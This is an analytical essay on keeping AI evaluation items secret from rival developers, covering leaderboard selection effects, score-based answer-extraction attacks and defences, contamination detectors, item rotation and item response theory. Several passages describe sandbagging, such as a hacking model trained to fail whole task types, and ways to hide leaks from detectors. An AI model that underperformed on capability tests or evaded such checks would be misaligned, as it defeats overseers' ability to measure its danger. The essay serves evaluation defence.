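Choosing the best of several noisy results raises the published score even if all the models are equally good. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy got a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. The difference is within the margin of error, but a company that could discard the lower rating would still benefit. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097. The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggest bigger gains but are hard to rely on, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one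 place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the Arena.

Selection can lower a score just as well as raise it. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of solving each of 100 items, and it passes a dangerous-ability test if it solves fewer than 50. It will pass by luck about 13% of the time. If a developer who hasn't seen any of the questions can submit 27 equally capable variants, and their results vary independently, the chance that at least one passes is $1-(1-0.13)^{27}$, or about 98%. With 500 items and the same 50% threshold, each variant passes about 1% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the 27 passes falls to about a quarter.

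### How scores alone give answers away

A developer can learn a little about the answers from each score, which works better than submitting guesses and hoping for a lucky one. Suppose a test has $n$ yes-or-no items and the evaluator returns the exact score of every submission. A guesser who knows nothing about the subject fills in $k$ answer sheets at random.

A random answer sheet gets about half of the items right, but seldom exactly half. On a test of $n$ items, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$. On average it differs from $n/2$ by about $\sqrt{n/(2\pi)}$, or about 9 items on a 500-item test.

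The guesser now takes every sheet that scored below half and flips all its answers, which puts it the same distance above half. On any particular item, each sheet is now correct with probability

$$\frac12+\delta,\qquad \delta\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}.$$

For 500 items this is about 51.8%, a tiny advantage. But the guesser has $k$ such sheets, and can let them vote on each item. The number of correct votes averages $k(\tfrac12+\delta)$, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k}/2$. The average is therefore $k\delta$ votes above the half needed to win, or $2\delta\sqrt{k}$ standard deviations. If $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than $x$ standard deviations above its mean, the expected final score is about

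$$\Phi\!\left(2\delta\sqrt{k}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right).$$

With 100 submissions on 500 items, the vote would score $\Phi(0.357)$, or about 64%. Picking the best of the 100 random sheets would give about 56%. With 500 submissions, the vote would reach about 79%. On new questions, the guesser would still score 50%.

Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a slightly different form of this attack in *The Ladder*. Their version discards the low-scoring sheets instead of flipping them, and they prove that the gain grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. The attack works even when the reported scores are off by as much as $1/\sqrt{n}$, about 4.5 percentage points for 500 items, so rounding scores to the nearest whole percentage wouldn't stop it.

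If the test reports exact scores, a more patient guesser can work out all 500 answers in 500 submissions. It first answers "yes" to every item, then changes one answer at a time and checks whether the score goes up or down.

The guesser doesn't have to read the questions. It could submit a hundred programs that each convert the text of a question into a random-looking but repeatable yes or no, and then submit one that combines them by vote. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites both Schaeffer's work and *The Leaderboard Illusion* in arguing for tests that hide the questions from the developer, but hiding them doesn't stop this attack if the developer can keep submitting models and seeing their scores. An evaluator who inspected the submissions would probably notice a program that guesses at random. It would be much harder to object to a weaker form of the attack,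 in which a developer submits a hundred ordinary versions of a model and keeps whichever changes moved the score in the direction it wanted.

Reusing a test seems to do little damage when people aren't trying to cheat. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues were surprised by earlier findings that years of reuse had barely affected the ranking of models on ImageNet, an image-recognition test. The same was true of competitions on Kaggle. They still recommend treating a test of modern AI as leaked from the moment anyone sends it to a model. A rival state has much more reason than a Kaggle contestant to attack the test deliberately.

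### The Ladder

As a defense, Blum and Hardt propose reporting fewer scores. Under their method, the Ladder, the evaluator announces a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the previous best. Most of the random sheets in the attack fail to beat the previous best by that margin, so the guesser learns almost nothing from them.

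The proof uses the fact that scores run from 0 to 1. With a margin of $\eta$, a participant can therefore set a new record at most about $1/\eta$ times, which leaves relatively few sequences of replies to exploit. The error in the best reported score grows no faster than $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, whereas ordinary scoring allows an error that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. When Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 4,000 hidden answers, ordinary scoring soon gave badly inflated results, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce.

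The drawback of the Ladder is that developers can't see small improvements. Another version sets the margin automatically from the number of items on which the new submission and the previous best differ. If two models differ on 10% of 500 items, the new one must gain about 7 before the evaluator reports any change. Honest contestants may hardly notice. When Blum and Hardt reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, only a few places in the top ten changed.

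The Ladder's mathematical guarantee is weak for short tests, however. For $k = 100$ submissions on $n = 500$ items, $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$ is about 0.21, so the proof allows an error of about 21 percentage points before any constant factor. A government with 100 carefully written hacking tasks would have to rely on the method doing better in practice than the proof guarantees. If it expected developers to aim for a low score, it would also have to reverse the method and report only new lows.

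A state can also submit models under several names. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls, so ten cooperating companies would require about ten times as many items. The testing state could treat all developers in the rival country as a single participant, but then an honest company might get no useful feedback because a competitor already had the best score.

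### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a different approach, which uses two sets of questions drawn in the same way. The developer practices on one set, and the evaluator keeps the other (the holdout). For each submission, the evaluator compares the scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the practice score, which the developer already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. The evaluator also adds noise to the comparison, so the developer can't find the exact point at which the answer changes. After returning a fixed number of these noisy holdout scores, the evaluator stops answering.

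To test the method, Dwork and colleagues generated data with random labels, which no one can predict with better than 50% accuracy. They used the holdout to help choose the variables for a prediction rule, then again to score the rule. With ordinary scoring, the rule appeared to be over 63% accurate. The reusable holdout prevented this inflated score, but the accuracy it gave could be off by up to 4 percentage points, because that was the threshold.

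An error of 4 points is tolerable for someone developing a product. Under an agreement with a limit of 50%, an evaluator with that error couldn't reliably tell a compliant model at 48% from a violating one at 52%. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many items. The method also requires the testing state to hand over a practice set that closely resembles the secret one. For a test of weapons knowledge, handing over that set could be worse than the leak the method is meant to prevent.

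Dwork and colleagues' second method is closer to what an agreement might use. The evaluator gives only yes-or-no answers, for example to whether a score is above the limit, and stops after a set number of questions or a smaller set number of "yes" answers. This reveals very little, but a developer whose model fails won't learn by how much, and it may suspect that the test was unfair. None of these methods helps once the developer has the questions, since they only restrict what it can learn from the scores.

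## Can the testing state tell that its questions have leaked?

The testing state can sometimes tell, but usually only if it prepared for a leak before it ran the test. Some detection methods need only the model's answers, which anyone can get over an API. Others need the probability the model assigns to each word, or the model's weights. Detection also depends on whether only the questions leaked, as they would through API logs, or the answer key did too.

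### Marker strings

A marker string, or canary string, is a long random sequence of characters that test writers put in their files. Researchers introduced the idea in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, they wanted the tasks and any discussion of them to include the string so that developers could filter those pages out of their training data. The string can also reveal leakage, because a model that can reproduce it was almost certainly trained on text containing it.

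The string has to be random because models can sometimes reproduce ordinary text they were not trained on. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers identified passages a model could complete, removed them from its training data, and retrained it from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them word for word, mostly because near-copies remained in the data or the text followed a predictable pattern.

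A developer can delete a marker, so a model's failure to recite one doesn't show that the questions stayed secret. In a test over an API, a marker in the prompts would also help the developer find the test items in its logs. The testing state would do better to put the marker in the answer key, which it never sends. If a model recited that marker, it would suggest that someone had stolen the key or an insider had leaked it. Weinberg (2026), in *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data*, proposes hiding markers in text and code so that readers don't notice them. These are harder to delete, but they may not survive if the developer rewrites everything before training.

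### Exposed items against fresh ones

The testing state can also compare the model's scores on items that may have leaked and on fresh items of equal difficulty. This needs only the model's answers. Suppose a model solves 140 of 200 exposed items (70%) and 120 of 200 fresh ones (60%). If its true success rate were the same on both, the best estimate of that rate would be 65%, and the gap between the two scores would have a standard error of

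$$\sqrt{0.65\times 0.35\times\left(\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{200}\right)}\approx 4.8\text{ percentage points}.$$

The 10-point gap is 2.1 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large, in either direction, about 3.6% of the time. This suggests a leak but doesn't prove one. If the state ran the same check on 20 clean models, it would have about an even chance of seeing at least one such gap. And if the fresh items happen to be 5 points harder, only 5 points remain to be explained, and chance produces a gap that large nearly 30% of the time. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) uses a similar standard for gaps between original and altered questions, and calls a gap outside chance variation "evidence, not proof".

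The best protection against unequal difficulty is to write all 400 items together and pick at random which 200 to use first. Any difference in difficulty is then due to chance, which the calculation already allows for. But the state has to leave half the items unused until it suspects a leak, and small tests can still miss one. The developer in the earlier example taught its model to fail 11 of 100 hacking items, lowering its score from 60 to 49. If the model then scored 60 on 100 fresh items, a gap that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The state would need roughly 1,500 items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap.

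A developer can also shrink the gap between exposed and fresh items by training on many questions that resemble the leaked ones, which changes the model's behavior on the fresh items too. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) studies a related effect, in which training on copies of some benchmark items improves performance on others from the same benchmark. Deliberate failure can also extend to fresh items. The hacking model in the UK auditing contest had learned to fail a whole type of task, so it would presumably have failed both exposed and fresh items.

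In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) made the comparison more sensitive by having the model answer immediately, without reasoning step by step. One model they tested was DeepSeek-Math, whose developer had said it was trained on practice questions from the MATH benchmark. Without reasoning, it got 37% of those questions right, 30% when they were reworded, and 20% when the numbers were also changed. On questions published after its training, changing the numbers made no significant difference. When allowed to reason, the models did about equally well on the original and altered questions, so an ordinary comparison would have found no sign of leakage.

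This works for questions with short answers, but not for tasks like breaking into a computer, which take a model more than one step. It is also less dependable over an API, where the tester can only ask the model not to reason. Lan and colleagues expect that such requests may work less well on future models.

### The order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to check whether a model has learned the order of the questions in a test file. If the test's creators shuffled the questions before saving the file, a model that has never seen it would give the saved order a higher probability than another order only by chance. A model that trained on the file may have learned that order.

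The tester divides the file into $r$ blocks of neighboring questions. For each block, it asks how probable the model finds the text in the saved order, and compares this with the average for shuffled versions of the same block:

$$s_i=\log p(\text{block } i \text{ as saved})-\text{mean}\left[\log p(\text{block } i \text{ shuffled})\right].$$

If the file hasn't leaked, the $s_i$ should average zero. The tester calculates

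$$t=\frac{\bar s}{\sigma_s/\sqrt r},$$

where $\bar s$ is the average of the $s_i$ and $\sigma_s$ is their standard deviation. A large positive $t$ is evidence of a leak.

Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text that included known test sets. When the text contained ten copies of one 1,000-question set, their detection method gave a result that would have had a probability of about 2 in 100 billion if the set had not leaked. The method missed sets that appeared only once and became reliable at around four copies.

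The tester can choose the false alarm rate only if the questions were saved in random order. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, were not. They found little sign of leaks in the public models they checked. But *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports that the same test flagged nearly all the models in that study on some multilingual benchmarks.

The method needs the model's probabilities. The tester can calculate these from downloaded weights, but many APIs don't provide them. A developer can defeat the method by shuffling or rewording the questions before training. If the questions leaked through API logs, there may be no file order to detect, because each prompt arrived separately.

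Other statistical tests look for text that a model predicts suspiciously well, but they are often wrong. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three methods on 25 models, and only 201 of the 335 results were correct. One method wrongly indicated that the open model OLMo 2 had been trained on questions from two benchmarks, possibly because the comparison questions differed from the benchmark questions in difficulty or style. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that these tests can't replace a record of the training data. A rival state is unlikely to provide that record.

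### Planted answers and watermarks

A tester can make a leak easier to detect by altering some items in advance. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds one of several harmless phrases, such as "Go with your gut feeling", to some multiple-choice questions and changes the answer key for those questions to a letter randomly chosen for that phrase. A model that trained on these questions learns to choose that letter whenever it sees the phrase.

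A clean model can match a planted letter only by luck. With $B$ phrases and $K$ possible answers, the chance that it matches at least $\tau$ of them is

$$\sum_{i=\tau}^{B}\binom{B}{i}\left(\frac1K\right)^i\left(1-\frac1K\right)^{B-i}.$$

With eight phrases and ten possible answers, a clean model has a 0.000073% chance of seven or more matches. Cheng and colleagues caught all five of their contaminated models at that false alarm rate on one benchmark, at 0.000017% on another, and at 0.127% on a set of open-ended questions. These rates measure the risk of accusing a clean model, not how many leaks the method would miss. The signal weakened in some models when Cheng and colleagues mixed the test with other training data, and they don't promise to catch every contaminated model.

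DyePack needs only the model's answers, so it works over an API, but it depends on the answer key leaking. A developer that takes questions from its logs and works out the answers itself never sees the planted letters. A developer with the whole file could check the key with a stronger model and discard items whose answers look wrong. A developer that wanted a low score would train on wrong answers it chose itself, and its model would probably give the planted letters no more often than chance.

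A watermark is better suited to leaks through prompts, because it is in the wording of the question. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rephrase each question. At each step, a secret key and the preceding words determine which half of the vocabulary is "green", and the rephrasing model is nudged toward green words. Readers notice nothing, but a model that trains on the questions picks up a slight preference for the same words. The tester feeds the questions to the suspect model and counts how many of its next-word predictions are green.

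Sander and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on different numbers of copies of three watermarked benchmarks:

| Copies in training data | Increase in score | Chance of so strong a signal without a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 to 5 points | From about 6% to 0.0002%, depending on the benchmark |
| 8 | About 10 points | At most about 0.003% |
| 16 | 18 to 25 points | Less than one in a trillion |

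*STAMP Your Content* (2025) reports a comparison in which the method failed to detect a leak when the watermark was weaker and there were four copies. STAMP, which also uses watermarked rephrasings, detected the leak.

To run the check, the tester needs the model's weights or the owner's help. A state that suspects a closed model was trained on API logs may therefore have to wait until the developer publishes a model. Sander and colleagues designed the watermark for accidental leaks, and acknowledge that a developer could weaken it by rephrasing the questions again or avoid it by training only on the answers. Math and code are also harder to watermark because they leave less freedom in wording.

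### Tracing the source

The testing state may be able to trace a leak if it gives each recipient a slightly different version of the test. The simplest approach is to give each person a few items that nobody else has, but this easily produces false suspects. Suppose 40 people each have 10 unique items, and a model that has seen none of them has a 60% chance of solving each one. It will solve at least nine of a given person's ten items about 5% of the time, so about two innocent people will look guilty.

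Planted answers would be much more precise. If each of the 40 recipients had a version with eight phrases and different random letters, the chance that a clean model would match seven or more of any recipient's letters would be about 3 in 100,000. Sander and colleagues used a separate secret key for each benchmark, and a state could similarly use one for each recipient. But two recipients who compare their copies can find the differences and remove them. Even a clear match identifies only the copy, which a thief may have taken from its owner's laptop.

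The state can use the same idea as a weak check on a company's promise to delete prompts. It can send a random half of its items under a zero data retention agreement, withhold the other half, and then compare the scores of the company's next model on the two halves. A large gap would suggest that the company kept the prompts, but a small gap wouldn't show that it deleted them.

### Does later training hide the traces?

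Developers usually train a model in several stages, and later stages can make a leak harder to detect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on half of the questions in six benchmarks, with worked solutions, and tried ten detectors. They measured how often each detector ranked a leaked question above an unleaked one. The best detector scored 89%, where guessing would score 50%.

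Wang and colleagues then gave the model a short period of reinforcement learning, in which it attempted problems and was rewarded for correct answers. This stage used no leaked questions, but the best detector fell to 80%, and with more training several others fell almost to 50%. The model kept much of the benefit of cheating, averaging 45.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model that went through both stages without leaked questions. More ordinary training, in which the model imitates examples, didn't hide the leak. They found that reinforcement learning hid it mainly because of clipping, a common technique that limits how far each update can move the model.

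Leaking the test at the end of training worked even better for the cheater. Wang and colleagues took finished reasoning models and trained them further on the leaked questions, and one model's score rose from 48% to 60%. The detector that had scored 89% now averaged between 52% and 66%, depending on the model. The models had also become more confident on unleaked questions, which removed the contrast that the detectors rely on. Wang and colleagues want developers to release intermediate versions of their models so that outsiders can check each stage.

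A model can also be trained on leaked questions during reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that older detectors did little better than guessing at spotting this. The paper's method has the model solve a problem, then solve it again in a different way. If the model's word-by-word uncertainty hardly changes, it has probably trained on that problem. This improved detection by up to 30%, but it requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

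Lan and colleagues' probe, which makes the model answer without reasoning, detected leaks even in models that had trained on reworded questions and then gone through reinforcement learning. But these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and no developer was trying to defeat the check being tested.

### A leak or a deception?

Even overwhelming evidence that a model was trained on test items doesn't show that anyone meant to cheat. A developer may pick up a published test by accident or, as Lan and colleagues point out, unknowingly train on reworded questions from online discussions or another model's output. Meta denied accusations that it had trained Llama 4 on test data, as Cheng and colleagues note. Their method could have shown whether a marked test was in the training data, but not who put it there or why.

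A model may do worse on exposed items than on fresh ones for an innocent reason. Accidental training on correct answers would not explain the lower score, since it should raise the score. But a developer that finds a series of hacking requests in its logs may train its next model to refuse them, without knowing that they came from a foreign government's test.

Internal messages, or training files that label the items as a rival's test, would be much better evidence of intent. The testing state would probably need a source inside the company to get them, and might not be able to show them to anyone. They might also implicate only the company, because an engineer under pressure to improve a score can train on leaked items without an order from the government.

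## How often must the questions be replaced?

The testing state can't trust scores on leaked items, whether the leak was deliberate or accidental, and has to replace those items. Item rotation means replacing items on a schedule, without waiting for evidence of a leak. It only works if experts can write good items as fast as the tests use them up.

This problem arose in university admissions testing decades before it arose in AI. Education Week (1990) reported on a dispute over rules that would have made test makers disclose their questions. The Association of American Medical Colleges argued that disclosure would force it to write an expensive new admission test every time and would exhaust a finite supply of usable questions. A judge found that the disclosure requirement conflicted with federal copyright law.

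### The computerized GRE

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is an admission test for American graduate schools. In November 1993 its maker, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), introduced an adaptive version, in which a computer chooses each question based on the student's earlier answers. Students could take it on almost any day of the year, so one student could pass questions on to others who hadn't yet taken it.

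In 1994 the test preparation company Kaplan showed how easy this was. The most detailed account is by the judge in the lawsuit that followed (Motz 1997, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd.*). ETS used one pool of questions until the end of September 1994, then switched to a second. Kaplan had 22 employees take the test in the second half of the year. Four took it in August and saw the first pool, and the other 18 saw the second. Kaplan compiled a list of about 200 questions from what those 18 remembered and gave it to ETS in December.

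Kaplan said this was 70% to 80% of the questions on the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). If so, the pool held only about 250 to 290 questions. But Kaplan had a commercial interest in discrediting the test, and Motz thought the company had arguably overstated the problem. ETS's president, Nancy Cole, told the newspaper that ETS didn't "have an infinite supply of questions."

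ETS suspended the test for the last week of December, offered it in fewer weeks for most of 1995, and began rotating several pools. It also promised hundreds of extra questions and postponed the switch to a computer-only GRE, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995). Kaplan settled the lawsuit by paying $150,000 and agreeing not to memorize ETS questions again (Viadero, 1998). A testing state has no court in which it could get a similar promise from a rival government.

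Education Week (1999) reported that the cost of creating computerized tests and building test centers had strained ETS's $456 million budget and contributed to years of deficits, which led to layoffs.

### Exposure control

An adaptive test tends to overuse its best questions. The software picks the item that will reveal most about the current student, and the same few items are often the best choice for many students. *Overexposure and underexposure of items in computerized adaptive testing* (2001) notes that some items appear very often while others are hardly ever used. The simplest remedy is to choose at random among several good items. An ETS research report, *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* (1993), also develops a less well-known method by Sympson and Hetter.

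Suppose the software would select item $i$ for a share $s_i$ of students. Under the Sympson-Hetter method, the item then has only a probability $k_i$ of actually appearing, so its exposure rate is $r_i=s_ik_i$. To keep this below a cap $r_{\max}$, the test maker sets

$$k_i=\min\left(1,\frac{r_{\max}}{s_i}\right).$$

With a cap of 20%, an item that the software would select for half of all students gets $k_i=0.4$. When the software passes over that item, it moves to the next best one, which then appears more often. The test maker therefore tries the procedure on thousands of simulated students, adjusts the values of $k_i$, and repeats until no item exceeds the cap. Students get slightly less informative questions as a result, so the test must be longer to stay as precise.

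Test makers also track overlap, the average share of questions that two students have in common. *Controlling item exposure and test overlap in computerized adaptive testing* extends the Sympson-Hetter method to control both. If each student gets $n$ items from a pool of $N$, the expected overlap is

$$\frac{n}{N}+\frac{N}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}(r_i).$$

If each test draws 60 questions from a pool of 300, two tests will share at least 20% of their questions on average. If the questions' exposure rates (the share of tests in which each one appears) vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average overlap doubles to 40%.

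Neither measure stops an organized group. Under a 20% cap, the chance that at least one of 18 people sees a given item is $1-0.8^{18}$, or about 98%. Even if each person remembers only a third of what they see, the group will bring back about 71% of the pool. ETS staff knew of this weakness before the launch. *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, a group critical of standardized testing, quotes internal ETS documents from the lawsuit, including a test designer's warning that exposure control couldn't rule out organized memorizing.

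An AI developer can collect test questions much more easily than Kaplan could. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that people have limited memories, whereas an API log can hold every question in full. Giving each question to only a fifth of the models tested makes little difference if one of those models belongs to the rival. For a closed foreign model, the safe limit is probably one use per question.

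### How many items does a test need?

If each item can be used only once, the length of the test determines how fast the supply runs down. CAISI calculates its overall capability scores with item response theory, a statistical method developed for exams like the GRE. (The US government has since renamed CAISI, whose official page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is its parent agency.)

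In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI (2026) used the simplest version of the theory, which has one parameter per item. A model has an ability $\theta$, an item has a difficulty $\delta$, and the model solves the item with probability

$$p=\sigma(\theta-\delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, by $e$, or about 2.7.

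To see how precisely a test measures $\theta$, let $x$ be 1 if the model solves an item and 0 if it fails. The logarithm of the probability of that result is $x\log p+(1-x)\log(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $x-p$. The variance of this derivative is the item's information about $\theta$:

$$I=p(1-p)\le\frac14.$$

Information from separate items adds up, so $n$ items provide at most $n/4$. The standard error is about one over the square root of the total information:

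$$\mathrm{SE}(\theta)\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt{n/4}}=\frac{2}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 200 items, the standard error of $\theta$ is at least about 0.14. On the scale CAISI used for DeepSeek V4, a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task, so one unit of $\theta$ is $200/\ln 3$, or about 182 points. The standard error is therefore at least 26 points, and the 95% margin is at least about 50 points either way. CAISI reported a margin of 28 points for DeepSeek V4, which would require at least 650 graded answers under the same formula.

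The formula also assumes that every item is at the ideal difficulty. If the model solves 90% of the items, each provides only 0.09 units, and 200 of them are worth no more than 72 ideal ones. An evaluator may therefore have to replace even unleaked items once models become too good at them. The leading model on one coding test listed by Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, scores 99.4%, and at that level 200 items are worth about five ideal ones.

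Choosing items to suit the model can make a pool last longer. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* cites one project that cut six benchmarks from a total of 28,632 items to less than 3% of that number, and another that picks the most informative item at each step of the test. In versions of the theory with more parameters, some items distinguish strong models from weak ones more sharply than others, and those items can provide more than 0.25 units of information. But a test that relies on a few excellent items will use those up first, as the adaptive GRE did.

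### How long does a pool last?

Suppose a testing state has 2,000 items, uses 200 in each test, evaluates five rival models a year and never reuses an item. Its pool lasts

$$\frac{2000}{200\times5}=2\text{ years}.$$

A realistic testing rate is five models a year. CAISI (2025) evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and NIST's news page for 2026 lists items on DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3, the last two from the Chinese company Z.ai.

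The state may run out of questions sooner if it also has to investigate leaks. As calculated earlier, reliably detecting a 5-point gap in scores between exposed and fresh questions would take about 1,500 fresh ones, or three-quarters of the pool.

Test questions are much easier to keep secret when the model is open-weight. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using the developers' APIs, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It could therefore test both models on PortBench, its unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, without showing Z.ai or DeepSeek the tasks. PortBench is semi-private because CAISI used cloud APIs to test the American models.

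A state that tests a model before its weights are available doesn't have this advantage. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights. They say they ran only a selective set of tests because of how the model was hosted. They don't say whether they were worried about leaks, but an evaluator in that position has good reason to hold back its private test items.

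### Counting only the first encounter

Evaluators need fewer questions if they give the same set to several developers, as long as each developer sees it only once. Scale AI adopted this rule for the private-test leaderboards it announced in *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024). By default, a model is eligible only if its developer has never had a model tested on those prompts before, since the developer may have trained later models on them.

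The rule allows exceptions for major model launches if Scale AI thinks the risk is low. Scale AI said it would gray out these models and note the risk. It also planned to refresh the leaderboards several times a year, but Truong and colleagues describe the updates as irregular. The private sets had roughly 1,000 examples each, according to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, so replacing them all that often would be a lot of work.

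Scale Labs still states the first-encounter rule, yet some of its boards list several models from the same developer. One coding board lists Anthropic's Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The exception may cover some of these entries, and the site also includes public tests, for which the rule would make little sense. But a leaderboard limited to one model per company would soon be of little use to readers, so the pressure to make exceptions is constant.

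For a testing state, the benefit depends on whether companies in the rival country share what they see. Of the five Chinese models on CAISI's list, two are from Moonshot, two from Z.ai and one from DeepSeek. If all five had been closed and the companies had not shared their logs, two sets of 200 items would have been enough. At that rate, the pool of 2,000 would last five years. If the Chinese government collected the logs and gave them to the other companies, the pool would last two years again. A cautious tester would assume that the government could do this whenever it thought the test important enough.

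Testing several models at the same time also saves items. A developer can't train a finished model on a test it hasn't yet seen, so a state could give the same 200 items to every leading model in one week and then retire them. At one round a year, 2,000 items would last ten years. But a model released just after a round might go untested for nearly a year.

### Connecting new tests to old ones

Replacing every item also makes it hard to compare models tested in different years. If last year's model solved 60% of the old items and this year's solves 50% of the new ones, the new model may be weaker or the new items may be harder. The equation for $p$ doesn't show which, because adding the same number to every $\theta$ and every $\delta$ on one test leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

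Test makers usually solve this with anchor items, which appear in both tests. Their difficulty is known from the old test, so test makers can use them to put the new results on the old scale. But anchors have to stay in use while the other items are replaced, so they are the most exposed items in the test.

Suppose only one model has taken a new test with 40 anchors and 160 new items. Nobody knows how hard the new items are, so only the anchors can be used to estimate the model's ability. The standard error of that estimate is at least 58 points, compared with 26 if the difficulties of all 200 items were known.

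Leaked anchors do far more damage than this. If a model would normally solve half of the anchors but its developer has trained it to solve three-quarters, its odds of success triple and it gains 200 points on CAISI's scale. A developer that wanted the model to look harmless could train it to solve only a quarter, and it would lose 200 points. The error also spreads to new items. If the model is rated 200 points too high and solves half of the new items, those items are rated 200 points too hard, and the next honestly trained model to solve half of them also scores 200 points too high.

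The testing state can limit the damage by testing models it trusts on all 200 items. It then knows the difficulty of the new items, and the anchors are only a fifth of the evidence. If all the items are equally hard, the cheating model's overall score rises from 50% to 55%, which adds about 37 points. The state can also compare the model's scores on the anchors and the new items, and drop the anchors if the scores differ.

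CAISI's method has some of this protection. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted 35 models and 15 benchmarks together, including older tests such as Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The older benchmarks help place old and new models on one scale, but developers have had plenty of time to train on them. Neither this assessment nor the one of DeepSeek V4 estimates how much such training might have shifted the scale. In a NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend statistical models that estimate item difficulty and the uncertainty in the results. These would at least help evaluators notice items with unusual results.

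AI evaluators can connect a new test to an old scale in a way ETS never could, because a downloaded model stays the same between tests, while a student may learn something. The testing state can keep a collection of old open-weight models and run them on each new set of items inside its own building. It then doesn't need to reuse any items on the rival's latest model.

The method works less well for hard items, because old models may fail nearly all of them. If a reference model solves 2% of the new items, its result on each one provides only about 0.02 units of information about that item's difficulty. The method also assumes, as the one-parameter model does, that an item is equally difficult for every model of the same ability. That could easily be wrong for models trained on different languages or kinds of software.

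### How quickly public benchmarks wear out

Recent coding benchmarks have lasted no longer than about the two years used in the pool calculation. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in August 2024. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called it "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. By August 2026, OpenAI had audited the public part of SWE-bench Pro and withdrawn that recommendation, according to Hanks's *SWE-bench Pro* (2026). *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, a set of 113 problems checked by experts.

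CAISI still included SWE-bench Verified in its July assessment of GLM-5.2, five months after OpenAI stopped using it. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare new models with older ones that took the same test, but developers may well have trained their models on it. ARC Prize's practice of releasing a new version of its test about once a year seems more cautious.

Scale Labs had taken precautions against leakage with SWE-bench Pro. It says the benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 code repositories, including 276 from the private code of 18 startups. The 731 public tasks come from projects whose licenses require anyone who redistributes the code to share it on the same terms. Scale Labs hoped these licenses would discourage companies from training on the code, but they are unlikely to deter a rival government.

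### Can software write the new items?

Truong and colleagues describe benchmarks that build new questions and answers automatically, from templates or by adding random variation, so that each model gets questions nobody has seen before. This is easy and nearly free for arithmetic, because a program can change the numbers in a word problem and calculate the new answer.

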